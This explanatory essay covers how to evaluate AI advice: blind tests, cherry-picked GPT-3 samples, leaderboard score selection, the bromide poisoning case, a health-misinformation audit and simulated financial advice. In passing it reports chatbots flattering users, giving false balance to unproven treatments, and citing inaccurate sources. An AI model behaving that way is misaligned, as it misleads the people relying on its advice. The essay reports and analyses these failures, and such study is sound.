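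Wilberg is open about most of the limits. He calls the post a personal experiment and asks for research with many more people, several prompts for each model, and controls for users' characteristics. Summaries of the results can leave out these cautions. PulseAugur's aggregator page, *AI tools offer mixed results for personal life strategy advice*, credits the post to Wilberg and carries a summary written by a language model. According to the summary, custom-prompted versions of Claude outperformed the commercial tools and the standard models. It does not mention that each score was a single rating, or that one of those versions tied for last place. An added line about impact suggests "a shift in specialized AI applications".

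### A test one person could run

A study as large as the one Wilberg asks for needs funding, but one person could answer a smaller question with some help and a few free evenings. Suppose Ruth wants to know whether she prefers a chatbot's advice to a friend's. Her friend Nadia will give advice, and another friend, Joe, will handle the texts so that Ruth doesn't know which are Nadia's and which are the chatbot's.

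Before anyone uses the chatbot, Ruth writes down 20 situations in which she might want advice, with a paragraph of background for each. One is whether to leave her job, and others might be whether to lend her cousin money or how to tell her landlord about the damp. Fixing the list in advance stops her from dropping the questions that the chatbot answers badly. Few people face 20 decisions at once, so she may have to include some from the past. She knows how those turned out, though, and may favour advice that matches what she did.

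Joe gives each situation to the chatbot in a fresh session, with its memory and any personal instructions switched off, so that its advice about the cousin cannot affect its advice about the job. He keeps the first reply, regardless of quality, and notes the model version and the date. Nadia receives the same 20 texts and writes her advice without AI. At 15 minutes each, this will take her five hours, probably more time than any other part of the test.

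Both advisers get the same instruction to write 150 to 200 words of plain prose, with no headings or lists. Joe corrects spelling mistakes, puts everything in the same typeface and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which text to label A. He then shuffles the 20 pairs. For each pair, Ruth marks the advice she would rather have received, and she has to choose even when it is close.

Ruth should also guess which text came from the chatbot. If she is right almost every time, the blinding has failed, and her choices may partly reflect her opinion of chatbots or of Nadia. This is more likely because Nadia is a friend and may remember, for example, that the cousin never repaid the last loan. Mentioning it would improve her advice but also reveal that she wrote it. Ruth could ask her to use only what is on the page. That would make the comparison fairer and the blinding less likely to fail, but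 the test would leave out a friend's knowledge, which is one of the main reasons for asking a friend.

When Ruth has finished, Joe counts how often she chose the chatbot. If she had no real preference between the two sources, her choices would be like 20 coin tosses. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses, 21,700 (2.1%) contain 15 or more heads. A result of 15 for Nadia would have been just as striking, so Joe doubles the figure to 4.1%. This is the two-sided p-value of a sign test, the chance of a result at least this lopsided if there is no real preference. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

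| Times Ruth chose the chatbot | Two-sided p-value | 95% interval for her long-run preference |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | 0.26 | 43% to 82% |
| 14 of 20 | 0.12 | 48% to 85% |
| 15 of 20 | 0.04 | 53% to 89% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.01 | 58% to 92% |

The last column gives the Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range for how often Ruth would choose the chatbot if she kept judging pairs of the same kind indefinitely. With 15 choices out of 20, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from just over half to almost nine in ten. With 14, it could also be just under half. A single close decision about the landlord could therefore move the result across the conventional threshold for significance, so Ruth would do better to report the count and the interval than to use the word "significant".

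A result below 15 would not show that the two sources are equally good. If Ruth's true rate of preferring the chatbot were 60%, she would reach 15 only about one time in eight. At 70%, she would still fall short more often than not. To have a good chance of detecting a 60% preference, she would need about 200 situations, which would take Nadia 50 hours.

Counting preferences also doesn't show how strong they are. The chatbot could win 15 times by a little and lose once by telling Ruth to do something dangerous. To record that difference, Ruth might also score both texts on Wilberg's scale, from −5 to +5, as well as choosing between them. But even if none of the chatbot's 20 replies were harmful, the true rate of harmful replies could plausibly be as high as 14%.

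The rules that make the comparison fair also make it less like ordinary use. A chatbot limited to 200 words can't ask Ruth what she meant, and she can't argue with it. Wilberg's best result came from that kind of exchange, and this test would have missed it. Ruth could allow both advisers three rounds of questions, with Joe passing the messages between them and her, but she would soon recognize which was which from their manner.

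Ruth may prefer the advice that flatters her, and hiding the source doesn't prevent this. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* asked raters to predict which advice the person would most want at that moment, with an emphasis on comfort and validation, and analysed this separately from a question with a different time horizon. Ruth could likewise mark her choices again a month later, before Joe tells her the sources, though she would still be judging the text of the advice rather than the results of following it.

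A clear result would show that Ruth tends to prefer one version of one chatbot to Nadia on questions like these, but her brother might choose differently. Other people could run the test themselves, but if 25 did so and none had a real preference between the chatbot and their friend, about one would still get a significant result by chance. That person would probably be the most eager to publish it.

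## Published successes and published failures

Before ChatGPT, most people judged language models by examples that someone else had picked. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and at first let only selected people use it. A user typed some text and the model continued it, perhaps with a poem, a dialogue or a line of code. Everyone else saw the continuations that these users chose to publish.

The writer Gwern Branwen got access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and compiled a long collection of its poems, parodies, dialogues and puns. To get a parody, he might type a title and two or three opening sentences in the right style, adjust the setting that controls how unusual the model's word choices are, and read the results until he found one worth showing. Andrew Mayne got GPT-3 to recommend books, and Sharif Shameem got it to write code for simple web pages from a description of, for example, five buttons.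 The code often worked or needed only small repairs.

Branwen also reported roughly how much he threw away. With the largest version of GPT-2, the previous model, he had read 50 to 100 poems for each one he selected. With GPT-3 the number fell to about five, and perhaps as low as three. This ratio is better evidence of progress than the poems are. Ten good poems would take about 50 tries with GPT-3 and 500 to 1,000 with GPT-2, but a reader who sees only the ten can't tell how many tries they took. (Branwen thought he would also have had to stitch GPT-2's samples together in secret to match his GPT-3 page.)

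Some of the selection could happen inside the software. GPT-3 had a "best of" option that generated several continuations and showed the user only the one the model gave the highest probability. Branwen suggested setting it as high as 20 for questions with a single right answer, though he found it made poems repetitive. Someone who used this option and posted the first reply they saw might have been posting one selected from 20.

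### What a sample can prove

Branwen argued that sampling can prove that a model has some knowledge, but not that the knowledge is missing. GPT-3 might fail because the prompt was unclear, the settings were wrong or the random draw was unlucky. He therefore thought critics should ask whether any prompt works, rather than whether a particular one does.

Some of GPT-3's published failures depended on how it was tested. Two critics, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, had collected questions that GPT-3 seemed unable to answer, but they had tested it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on an altered version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them. On one standard test of word meanings, GPT-3 at first did worse than guessing, but better prompts raised its score above 70%.

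The first half of the argument holds only if the success was unlikely to happen by luck. Branwen himself mentions the monkeys who would eventually type a page of Shakespeare. That page would not show that the monkeys knew the play, because they typed at random and a person picked it out. Luck would almost never produce a good poem in five tries, so his samples are strong evidence that GPT-3 could write good poems. A good answer to a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence. If Ruth's chatbot tossed a coin to decide whether she should resign, there would be a seven in eight chance of getting the wiser answer at least once in three tries.

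A model can also succeed by repeating text it has memorized. When Branwen asked for new versions of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", GPT-3 kept returning long pieces of the original, whatever settings he used. Readers who didn't know the poem would have been very impressed. Similarly, "save six months of expenses first" is common advice that suits many people who want to leave a job, so a model can repeat it without using anything Ruth wrote. She could check by changing a detail that ought to matter, such as whether her manager harasses her, and seeing whether the advice changes.

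The second half of the argument is strictly true, since no finite number of failures can rule out success with an untried prompt. But by that standard, no model could ever be criticized. Failures become stronger evidence as testers try more prompts and vary them, and Branwen himself accepted evidence of this kind. On one puzzle with the answer 0 or 1, he looked at the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to each answer. They stayed almost exactly even however many worked examples he added, and he concluded that the model was learning nothing from them.

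To someone seeking advice, a model's response to their own prompt also matters more than its response to the best possible prompt. Branwen could recognize a bad poem, so he could reject it and reword his prompt. A person who asks about a medicine usually can't tell when the reply is wrong, so they have no reason to try again. A bad answer to an ordinary question is bad advice, even if an expert could have gotten the right answer from the same model.

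### From a reply to a famous example

Ruth's screenshot could mislead its readers because she may have kept the best of several replies, clerks who got bland replies posted nothing, and the website promoted popular posts. Selection starts even before the model replies, since fans tend to ask for things they expect it to do well and critics look for its weak points. Editors also select which replies to publish, as when Tom's Guide printed only the winning answers in its job-interview test.

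The effect of keeping the best reply is the easiest to calculate. Suppose that a share *p* of a model's replies are excellent and that each try is independent of the others. The chance of getting at least one excellent reply in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 10% of replies are excellent, 20 tries will produce at least one excellent reply 88% of the time. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 20 replies will average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean.

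| Tries | Chance of at least one excellent reply | Average lead of the best reply over the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 |
| 5 | 41% | 1.2 standard deviations |
| 20 | 88% | 1.9 standard deviations |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 2.5 standard deviations |

Two equally good chatbots would therefore look very different if one person posted the first reply from one and the best of 20 from the other. The worst of 20 lies just as far below the mean, so a patient critic can make the same chatbot look terrible. (HealthBench, a test of health advice, makes deliberate use of this by scoring a model on the worst of several replies.)

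Selective posting and sharing each multiply the odds that a reply readers see is excellent. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are excellent, which is odds of 1 to 9, and users are ten times as likely to post an excellent reply as any other. The odds among posted replies are then 10 to 9, so 53% of them are excellent. If a website also shows excellent posts ten times as often as the rest, the odds become 100 to 9, and 92% of what readers see is excellent.

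The same calculation works for failures, including failures by the same model. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, and posting and sharing together make a dangerous reply 1,000 times as likely to reach readers as a harmless one. About half the replies readers see will then be dangerous.

The number of published failures also depends on how many people use the model. If 10,000 people each ask one question and the failure rate is 0.1%, about ten of them will have a failure to post. A rival with a 1% failure rate and only 1,000 such users would also produce about ten. Counting published failures is therefore a poor way to compare a popular chatbot with an obscure one unless we also know how many questions each answered.

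An individual user sees too few replies to notice a rare failure. If a model fails at a rate *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set an upper limit on the failure rate by finding the largest *f* that still leaves this chance at 5%. For 30 trials the limit is 9.5%, so 30 good replies in a row are compatible with a failure rate near 10%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 replies, a tester would need about 3,000 replies with no failures, all to questions that represent what people ask.

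A satisfied user and a newspaper reader alarmed by ten failures may therefore both be right about what they have seen, but neither has seen enough to know the failure rate.

### Twenty-seven versions of one model

Companies can also benefit from keeping the best of several tries. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. This is an informal blind test repeated on an enormous scale. The Arena uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. As in chess ratings, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

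Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these comparisons. They found that the Arena let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model under aliases and make public only the version they preferred. For January to March 2025, they identified 27 such versions from Meta, in the run-up to its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

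A model's score depends partly on its strength and partly on luck, since different voters with different prompts would have given it a different score. A company that publishes the highest of several scores is likely to publish one raised by luck. The expected value of the highest score is greater than that of any one score chosen in advance, as long as the scores vary at all.

Singh and colleagues tested how much luck could affect Arena scores by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice in March 2025 without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not surprising. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

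The calculation for the best of 20 also applies to Meta's 27 versions. A margin of error of 20 points implies a standard deviation of about 10, and the best of 27 lies on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. If all 27 versions had been identical and the Arena had measured them with this precision, the best would have scored about 20 points too high by luck alone. A 20-point lead over an equally good model corresponds to about 53% of the votes instead of 50%. Users would hardly notice the difference, but it could move a model several places up the table.

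Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so some of the gain from choosing among them would be real. Arena voters would like the chosen version more than the others, which is a sensible reason to release it. The size of the whole effect is unclear. Singh and colleagues report in their summary that testing ten versions raised the highest score in their simulation by about 100 points, but elsewhere they give about 50 points for 20 versions.

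The Arena's operators disputed the paper. They invited all companies to submit more models, and said that a company is not treated unfairly when a rival chooses to test more versions. Equal access would resolve the complaint about fairness, but it would not remove the luck, because every company would then publish its luckiest score. Scoring the chosen version only on new votes would remove that luck. Singh and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to test models before release. They recommend setting a public limit, such as three versions at a time, and publishing every score.

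Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than its rivals. These ties are a reason to look closely at their interpretation, though the experiment with two identical copies doesn't depend on that interpretation.

### A man poisoned by bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the most widely repeated failure of AI health advice. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water that staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than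 200 times the upper end of the normal range. Bromide was once a common ingredient of sedatives, and too much of it causes psychosis, among other symptoms.

As the patient recovered, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online, after consulting ChatGPT and reading there that bromide can replace chloride. The doctors think the reply was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. He went home after three weeks in hospital, and two weeks later he was still well without medication.

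A laboratory measured the patient's bromide level, and there is little doubt that bromide made him ill. ChatGPT's role is much less certain. The doctors never saw the conversation, so they do not know what he asked or what ChatGPT replied. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, both long since replaced. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide. It mentioned that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

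The doctors' own query is the best evidence in the report about ChatGPT. It supports the claim that ChatGPT 3.5 could name bromide as a replacement for chloride without warning against eating it. That might be a reasonable answer to a chemist. The report does not establish that ChatGPT told the man to eat bromide, or how often it gave replies like this.

We also can't know what the man would have done without ChatGPT. He might have given up, or he might have found another dangerous idea. Eichenberger and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient who wanted a substitute for salt. They are surely right, but the man may never have planned to ask an expert. He had studied nutrition at college and wanted to run an experiment on himself. He had already searched for advice on cutting out chloride and found only advice on cutting out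 sodium.

As the story spread, news coverage dropped most of these doubts. The New York Post's headline blamed "dangerous ChatGPT advice", and Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticised the headline for sensationalising a less dramatic article. Live Science covered the case when it came out in August 2025, in *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, and again later in *Diagnostic dilemma*. A reader who comes across five accounts of this one patient may feel that such cases keep happening.

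### The same question in October 2026

A later test suggests that chatbots may now handle the question better. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (14 October 2026), Sam Illingworth reported asking four chatbots the man's question and the five health questions that people most often ask AI. None repeated the error. He thought the answers were good, and that the problem was now what they left out.

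Because the original conversation is lost, Illingworth could only guess at the man's question. The doctors asked what can replace chloride, which is likely to get a very different reply from a request for a healthy way to eat less salt. Illingworth's test could have missed the original error just by making it clear that the question was about food.

Four replies are also very few. If each chatbot answered the salt question once, the failure rate could be as high as 53% by the formula for a run without failures. The true rate is probably far lower, but the main evidence for that is the models' improvement since 2023, and this test adds only a little.

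The results of retesting a famous failure are also hard to interpret because the chatbot may have had access to reports of it. By October 2026, the bromide story had been online for more than a year and could have appeared in a chatbot's training data or web search results. OpenAI had also told Live Science in 2025 that its safety teams were working to reduce such risks and to make its products urge people to seek professional advice. A good answer about bromide may therefore show only that a chatbot has learned about this particular danger. Asking about a harmful substitution that has never been in the news would be a better test of whether it recognises dangers of this kind.

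The doctors' query and Illingworth's test are compatible. The query shows that an old version of ChatGPT could make the error, and the test shows that four chatbots could avoid it in October 2026. The bromide case is too old to serve as evidence about today's chatbots, and the retest included far too few replies to prove that they are safe.

The omissions Illingworth complains about are harder to notice than plainly bad advice, which affects which failures become public. Most people can see that eating bromide was a mistake once a doctor has explained it. But people notice a missing warning only if they already know it should be there, so the person who most needed it is unlikely to post a screenshot. If chatbots now fail mainly by leaving things out, the failures that people share will not be representative of the ones that occur.

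### An audit of 250 answers

One remedy is to fix the questions in advance, have experts read every answer, and publish the totals. Tiller and colleagues did this in *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (BMJ Open, 2026). In February 2025 they asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok) 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers against criteria the researchers had set beforehand.

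Experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% (49 answers) highly problematic. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance. Nobody in the study took the advice, so the ratings reflect what the experts thought might happen.

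The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. They often gave scientific and unscientific claims similar weight, a fault known as false balance. When asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, for example, chatbots often explained that these were unproven but still suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies or special diets, according to HealthDay (2026). Some directed the user to clinics that offered these treatments.

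The researchers chose subjects in which misinformation is common and designed their questions to push the chatbots towards it, so the one-in-five figure was not meant to estimate how often chatbots' health answers are dangerous in general. One question, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) quotes, was how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. A good answer has to reject the premise that raw milk has those benefits. The researchers acknowledge that this approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are.

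The rate that users meet depends on what they ask. If a share *s* of their questions resembles those in the audit, their overall rate is

*s* × (rate on questions like the audit's) + (1 − *s*) × (rate on all other questions)

Suppose that chatbots give highly problematic answers to 20% of questions like the audit's and to 2% of the rest. If one question in ten is like the audit's, 3.8% of all answers will be highly problematic, and if half are, 11% will be. Of these figures, the audit estimates only the 20%. The others are invented, and finding their true values would require a sample of real conversations.

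The study also tested the free versions available in February 2025, and all five companies have since released newer models. Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science, points this out in The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice* and adds that paid versions might also have done better. However, he thinks the study is closer to ordinary use than it may appear, because most people use free versions and do not word their questions carefully.

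Half the questions were open, such as which supplements are best for health, and half were closed, with a limited choice of answers and often only one correct one. Experts rated 40 of the 125 open answers highly problematic (32%), compared with 9 of the 125 closed ones (7%). Eickhoff notes that most real health questions are open. If nine in ten of the audit's questions had been open and nothing else had changed, its overall rate would have risen from about 20% to about 30%. The even split may therefore make the audit's rate too low for ordinary users, although the loaded wording probably makes it too high.

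According to HealthDay, Tiller defends the loaded questions on the grounds that many people ask exactly those. Someone who already believes in raw milk will probably ask what its benefits are, rather than whether it has any. The audit may be a better guide for such people than a test with neutral questions, and they are also the people a bad answer is most likely to encourage.

Other studies suggest that the loaded questions are not the whole explanation. According to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, Draelos and colleagues tested four chatbots on questions from patients seeking medical advice. The chatbots gave problematic answers to 22% to 43% of the questions and unsafe answers to 5% to 13%. One of the four was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced.

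Tests of later chatbots have found fewer serious faults, though on narrower subjects. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, four chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave 44 answers about a wrist injury. Eight were inaccurate or misleading and none was potentially harmful, though with so few answers the true rate of harmful ones could still be as high as about 7%. In *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information*, ten of 100 answers about hand, foot and mouth disease were unsafe. Questions about a sore wrist give a chatbot fewer chances to recommend something dangerous than questions about cancer clinics, so these results can't show how much of the difference is due to better models.

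Unlike the bromide case, the audit has a denominator. The researchers counted all 250 answers, good and bad, so nobody could choose which ones to show. They can therefore make a claim about frequency, as long as they limit it to questions like theirs and to those five chatbots. The chatbots almost always sounded certain, so a user could not have picked out the 49 worst answers by their tone. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, in reply to questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments.

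The chatbots' references were also unreliable. When the researchers asked for ten scientific sources, the typical list scored only 40% for completeness, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. A layperson might reasonably take a tidy list of journal articles as a sign that the answer is sound.

Even careful totals can change as people repeat them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous, but the figure was one in five of all the answers and two in five of the problematic ones. According to BMJ Group's press release, 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were highly problematic, while The Straits Times gives the same figure as the share that were problematic to any degree. The Straits Times is almost certainly right. In the study, Grok gave only slightly more highly problematic answers than chance would predict, and 29 of the total of 49 would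 have been far more.

The audit did not find a significant difference in overall quality between the five chatbots, so it gives little reason to choose one over another. Its 250 answers came from only 50 questions, and a few unusually difficult questions could have raised the rate for all five. Because each chatbot answered each question only once, the audit, like Wilberg's table, can't show how much the answers would have differed a second time.

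## Business and financial advice asked repeatedly and in different words

The health audit asked each chatbot each question once. In the November 2025 One Useful Thing article defending informal tests, Ethan Mollick asked several models the same question ten times each. He gave them a short pitch for GuacaDrone, a company that would deliver guacamole by drone, and asked them to rate its viability from 1 to 10.

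Mollick himself would have given it 2 at most. The models were kinder, especially Grok and Microsoft Copilot, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 were more sceptical. Each model gave much the same rating from one run to the next, but the ratings varied widely between models. Mollick points out that if one model consistently rates ideas three or four points higher than another, the two will steer a company in different directions. (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes Grok, have all released newer models since.)

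With ten runs, luck is very unlikely to explain gaps of this size. Suppose a model's ratings vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. A three-point gap between two single ratings, like those in Wilberg's test of his life plans, could still be luck. But the difference between two averages of ten ratings would have a standard deviation of only 0.45 points, so a three-point gap would be nearly seven standard deviations.

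More runs can't show which model is right, though, because a model can be consistently wrong. Mollick's rating is an informed opinion, but nobody has tested it by launching the company.

All ten runs also used the same pitch. A model that gives GuacaDrone a 6 may rate drone businesses highly, or it may rate everything highly. Suppose one model rates a good business 9 and GuacaDrone 6, and another rates them 4 and 3. The second is closer to Mollick's view of GuacaDrone, but the first separates the two ideas better, so it would be more useful to someone choosing between them. To tell these cases apart, a tester would need pitches for a range of businesses, including good ones.

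Anyone who repeats the test should also check that every run uses the same model. In an August 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Mollick complained that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got one of the best models available and sometimes one of the worst. The model could even change within a conversation. Ten ratings from such a service could vary a lot even if each model behind it were perfectly consistent.

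### Interviewing a model

Mollick calls this kind of testing a job interview. Companies often choose a model by its benchmark scores, but they wouldn't hire a vice president on exam results alone, and they would take particular care over someone who would advise many people. He recommends that companies test models on realistic tasks from their own work, run each task several times, have experts judge the results, and repeat the tests several times a year as new models come out. He thinks an informal test can be enough for individuals.

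The argument is strongest for errors that always go in the same direction. If a model rates some ideas too high and others too low, its mistakes will partly cancel out over a thousand decisions. But if it rates every idea three points too high, a company that follows its advice will be too willing to back all of them.

Mollick's best example of a thorough interview is GDPval, a test by OpenAI. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote realistic projects that would take a person four to seven hours. Models and other experts completed the projects. A third group of experts then graded the results without knowing which were which, spending over an hour on each question. The best models beat the human experts at personal financial advisers' work, but clearly lost to pharmacists and estate agents.

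Few companies can pay for that much expert time. Experts may also disagree as much as the models do on a question like GuacaDrone's prospects, so a company could end up choosing the model that agrees with its own executives.

### A computed baseline

Questions about saving and investing are unusual because economists can calculate a best answer once they assume what the person wants and what risks the person faces. *AI Financial Advice*, by Taha Choukhmane and three colleagues, uses such a calculation as a baseline.

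They imagine a person who starts work at 22, retires at 65 and dies by 90. Each year the person may keep their job, change it or lose it, with probabilities estimated from US data. Safe savings earn 2% a year after inflation, while stocks earn 6.4 percentage points more on average but can fall sharply. The person decides each year how much to spend and how to divide the rest between the two. Leaving aside adjustments for household size and the chance of dying, the aim is to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

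Σ *β*ᵗ × *c*ₜ¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − *γ*)

Here *c*ₜ is spending in year *t*, *γ* measures how strongly the person dislikes risk, and *β* measures how much they care about next year compared with this one. With a *β* of 0.96, well-being next year counts 4% less than well-being now.

A computer can solve the problem by working backwards. In the last year of life, the best plan is to spend everything. Starting from there, the computer finds the best choice in the year before for every possible combination of savings, income and other circumstances, and continues back to age 22. The resulting plan covers every situation the person might face, including unemployment at 50.

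To see what language models advise, the researchers asked 1,000 US adults to write three prompts. One described their finances, one asked how much to spend over the coming year, and one asked how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. The researchers kept 952 sets, which averaged 97 words for all three prompts together. Fewer than half of the sets mentioned dollars. (Patients also leave out details when they ask about their symptoms.)

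The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives. Every year, each simulated person was assigned the prompts of a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with any figures changed to match the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 replied in up to 200 words, and a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turned the reply into dollar amounts. In one example, a 26-year-old with $24,380 in savings asked how to go out more without giving up saving. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund, regular investing and a separate account for fun, which GPT-5 Mini turned into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving. The simulation then drew the year's pay and investment returns at random and moved on to age 27.

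The researchers repeated the main tests with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra and got similar results. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

### How far the advice was from the optimum

The advice was sound on broad principles. In the simulation, people who followed it built up savings early, held most of their stocks in diversified funds, and gradually moved out of stocks after about 45. Almost all of them had passed $10,000 by age 30. Among real respondents, a third owned no stocks, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000.

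That comparison makes the advice look better than it would in practice, because the simulated people followed it perfectly every year from age 22. When the researchers instead applied a single year's advice to the respondents' actual finances, the share who owned stocks rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

The researchers summarised how far the advice was from the optimum by looking for the values of *β* and *γ* that would bring the optimal plan closest to the advice. They also tested what they called an academic prompt, which gave the person's full finances and the economic conditions to assume.

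| Prompts | Model | *β* | *γ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.2 | 1.034 | 5.3 |
| Ordinary | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.054 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.032 | 5.3 |
| Academic | GPT-5.2 | 0.990 | 4.7 |

The values of *γ* are normal for this kind of research, but a *β* above 1 is strange because it means caring more about next year than about this one. With *β* at 1.034 per year, well-being at 65 counts almost four times as much as well-being at 25. Hardly anyone feels this way, so people who followed the advice exactly would probably save more than they wanted to.

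Even with these values, the optimal plan did not match the advice at every age. Between 25 and 45, GPT-5.2 recommended holding less in stocks than was optimal. It also relied on rules of thumb. Almost a third of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and over 98% of the withdrawals it recommended in retirement were at or below 4% of savings, a popular rule among financial advisers. Hardly anyone following the optimal plan would withdraw so little.

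GPT-5.2's advice after a job loss is harder to defend. Losing a job cut a simulated person's income by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about half too. Under the optimal plan, spending barely fell because people drew on savings they had built up for such periods. Unemployed people in their fifties had $1.2 million on average (the richest will have raised this average), but on GPT-5.2's advice they spent about $25,000 a year, compared with $55,000 for those in work. The 4% rule would have let someone with $1.2 million withdraw $48,000 a year on top of unemployment benefit, although advisers designed that rule for retirees.

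Two features of the method could have produced this error, but neither accounts for it. If a reply named no amount to spend or save, GPT-5 Mini had to set the person's spending equal to their income, which would make spending fall whenever income did. GPT-5.2 also received information about a person's savings only if the original respondent had mentioned them. The researchers then ran a version in which GPT-5.2 received all the figures and gave dollar amounts itself, and the cut in spending after a job loss was nearly identical.

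### Ordinary prompts and academic ones

The academic prompt produced better results. Spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner, GPT-5.2 relied less on round numbers, and the estimate of *β* dropped to a more believable 0.99. Adding the missing figures to ordinary prompts had changed little, so most of the improvement must have come from something else in the academic prompt.

Several parts of the prompt could explain the improvement. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to act in its client's best interest and think step by step, and described it as trained in life cycle planning. They also told it that the client was single, had no dependents and did not care about wealth after death. The optimal plan is based on that last assumption too. A retired person who has no wish to leave money behind should spend their savings faster, so some of the improvement may have come from giving GPT-5.2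 this assumption. The researchers did not test these parts of the prompt one at a time.

GPT-5.2 still had one fault with both kinds of prompt. It mostly recommended where to put new savings and left the existing ones as they were. If stocks do well, they become a larger part of a person's savings and expose the person to more risk than they chose. Advisers usually recommend rebalancing, which here means selling some stocks to restore the original mix. A user who wants this advice would probably do better to ask for it directly.

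In *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, De Silva, one of the researchers, tells Blumberg (2026) that the wording of the questions "matters a ton". Choukhmane is more concerned about people who cannot be expected to word them well. He remarks in Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that regular people do not write prompts like finance professors. The results from ordinary prompts are therefore the ones relevant to them.

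### Whether the optimum is a fair standard

A computed baseline has an advantage over a human judge because it does not depend on how wise the advice sounds, and cautious advice usually sounds wise. If Ruth lost her job and a chatbot told her to halve her spending, she would probably think the advice sensible and might not notice that she could afford to spend more. The calculation exposes errors like this, and it did so for GPT-5.2 even though the researchers had chosen *β* and *γ* to bring the optimal plan as close as possible to the model's advice on saving and stocks.

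But the researchers acknowledge that precise recommendations depend on the assumptions behind the optimal plan, so they judged the advice mainly by broad principles when they compared it with people's actual behaviour. A real person may want to leave money to their children or retire at 58, and may be supporting a parent. The optimal plan also uses the odds of finding a new job, which someone who has just lost one doesn't know.

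The simulated people also had no debts and could not borrow, although "debt" was one of the most common words in the respondents' prompts. When a reply recommended paying off a credit card, GPT-5 Mini had to count the payments as spending, even though this may be the best advice in the reply for someone with a high-interest balance.

It may even be reasonable to recommend saving too much. The researchers suggest that if people usually save less than their target, setting the target too high may bring them closer to the right amount. Whether this works depends on how people respond to advice, and the study simulated only people who followed the advice exactly.

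These objections matter more for some findings than for others. The estimate of *β* depends heavily on what people want, and slow withdrawals in retirement make sense for someone who wants to leave an inheritance. It is much harder to think of reasonable preferences that would justify someone with a million dollars in the bank halving their spending after losing a job. The optimum is therefore more useful for finding advice that would be wrong under almost any assumptions than for grading a plan to within a few percentage points.

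De Silva also told Blumberg that AI improves on what many people rely on, such as the opinions of friends and relatives or a quick web search. His comparison is plausible but untested, because the study did not collect advice from friends or the web. It compared the AI's advice with how respondents saved and invested, regardless of what had influenced those choices.

### Changes that should not matter

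A model should often give different advice in response to different prompts. When respondents mentioned financial hardship, for instance, GPT-5.2 recommended that they save about 10 percentage points less of their income, which is reasonable if they needed the money for rent. To find out whether a model responds to something it should ignore, a tester has to change that and nothing else in the prompt.

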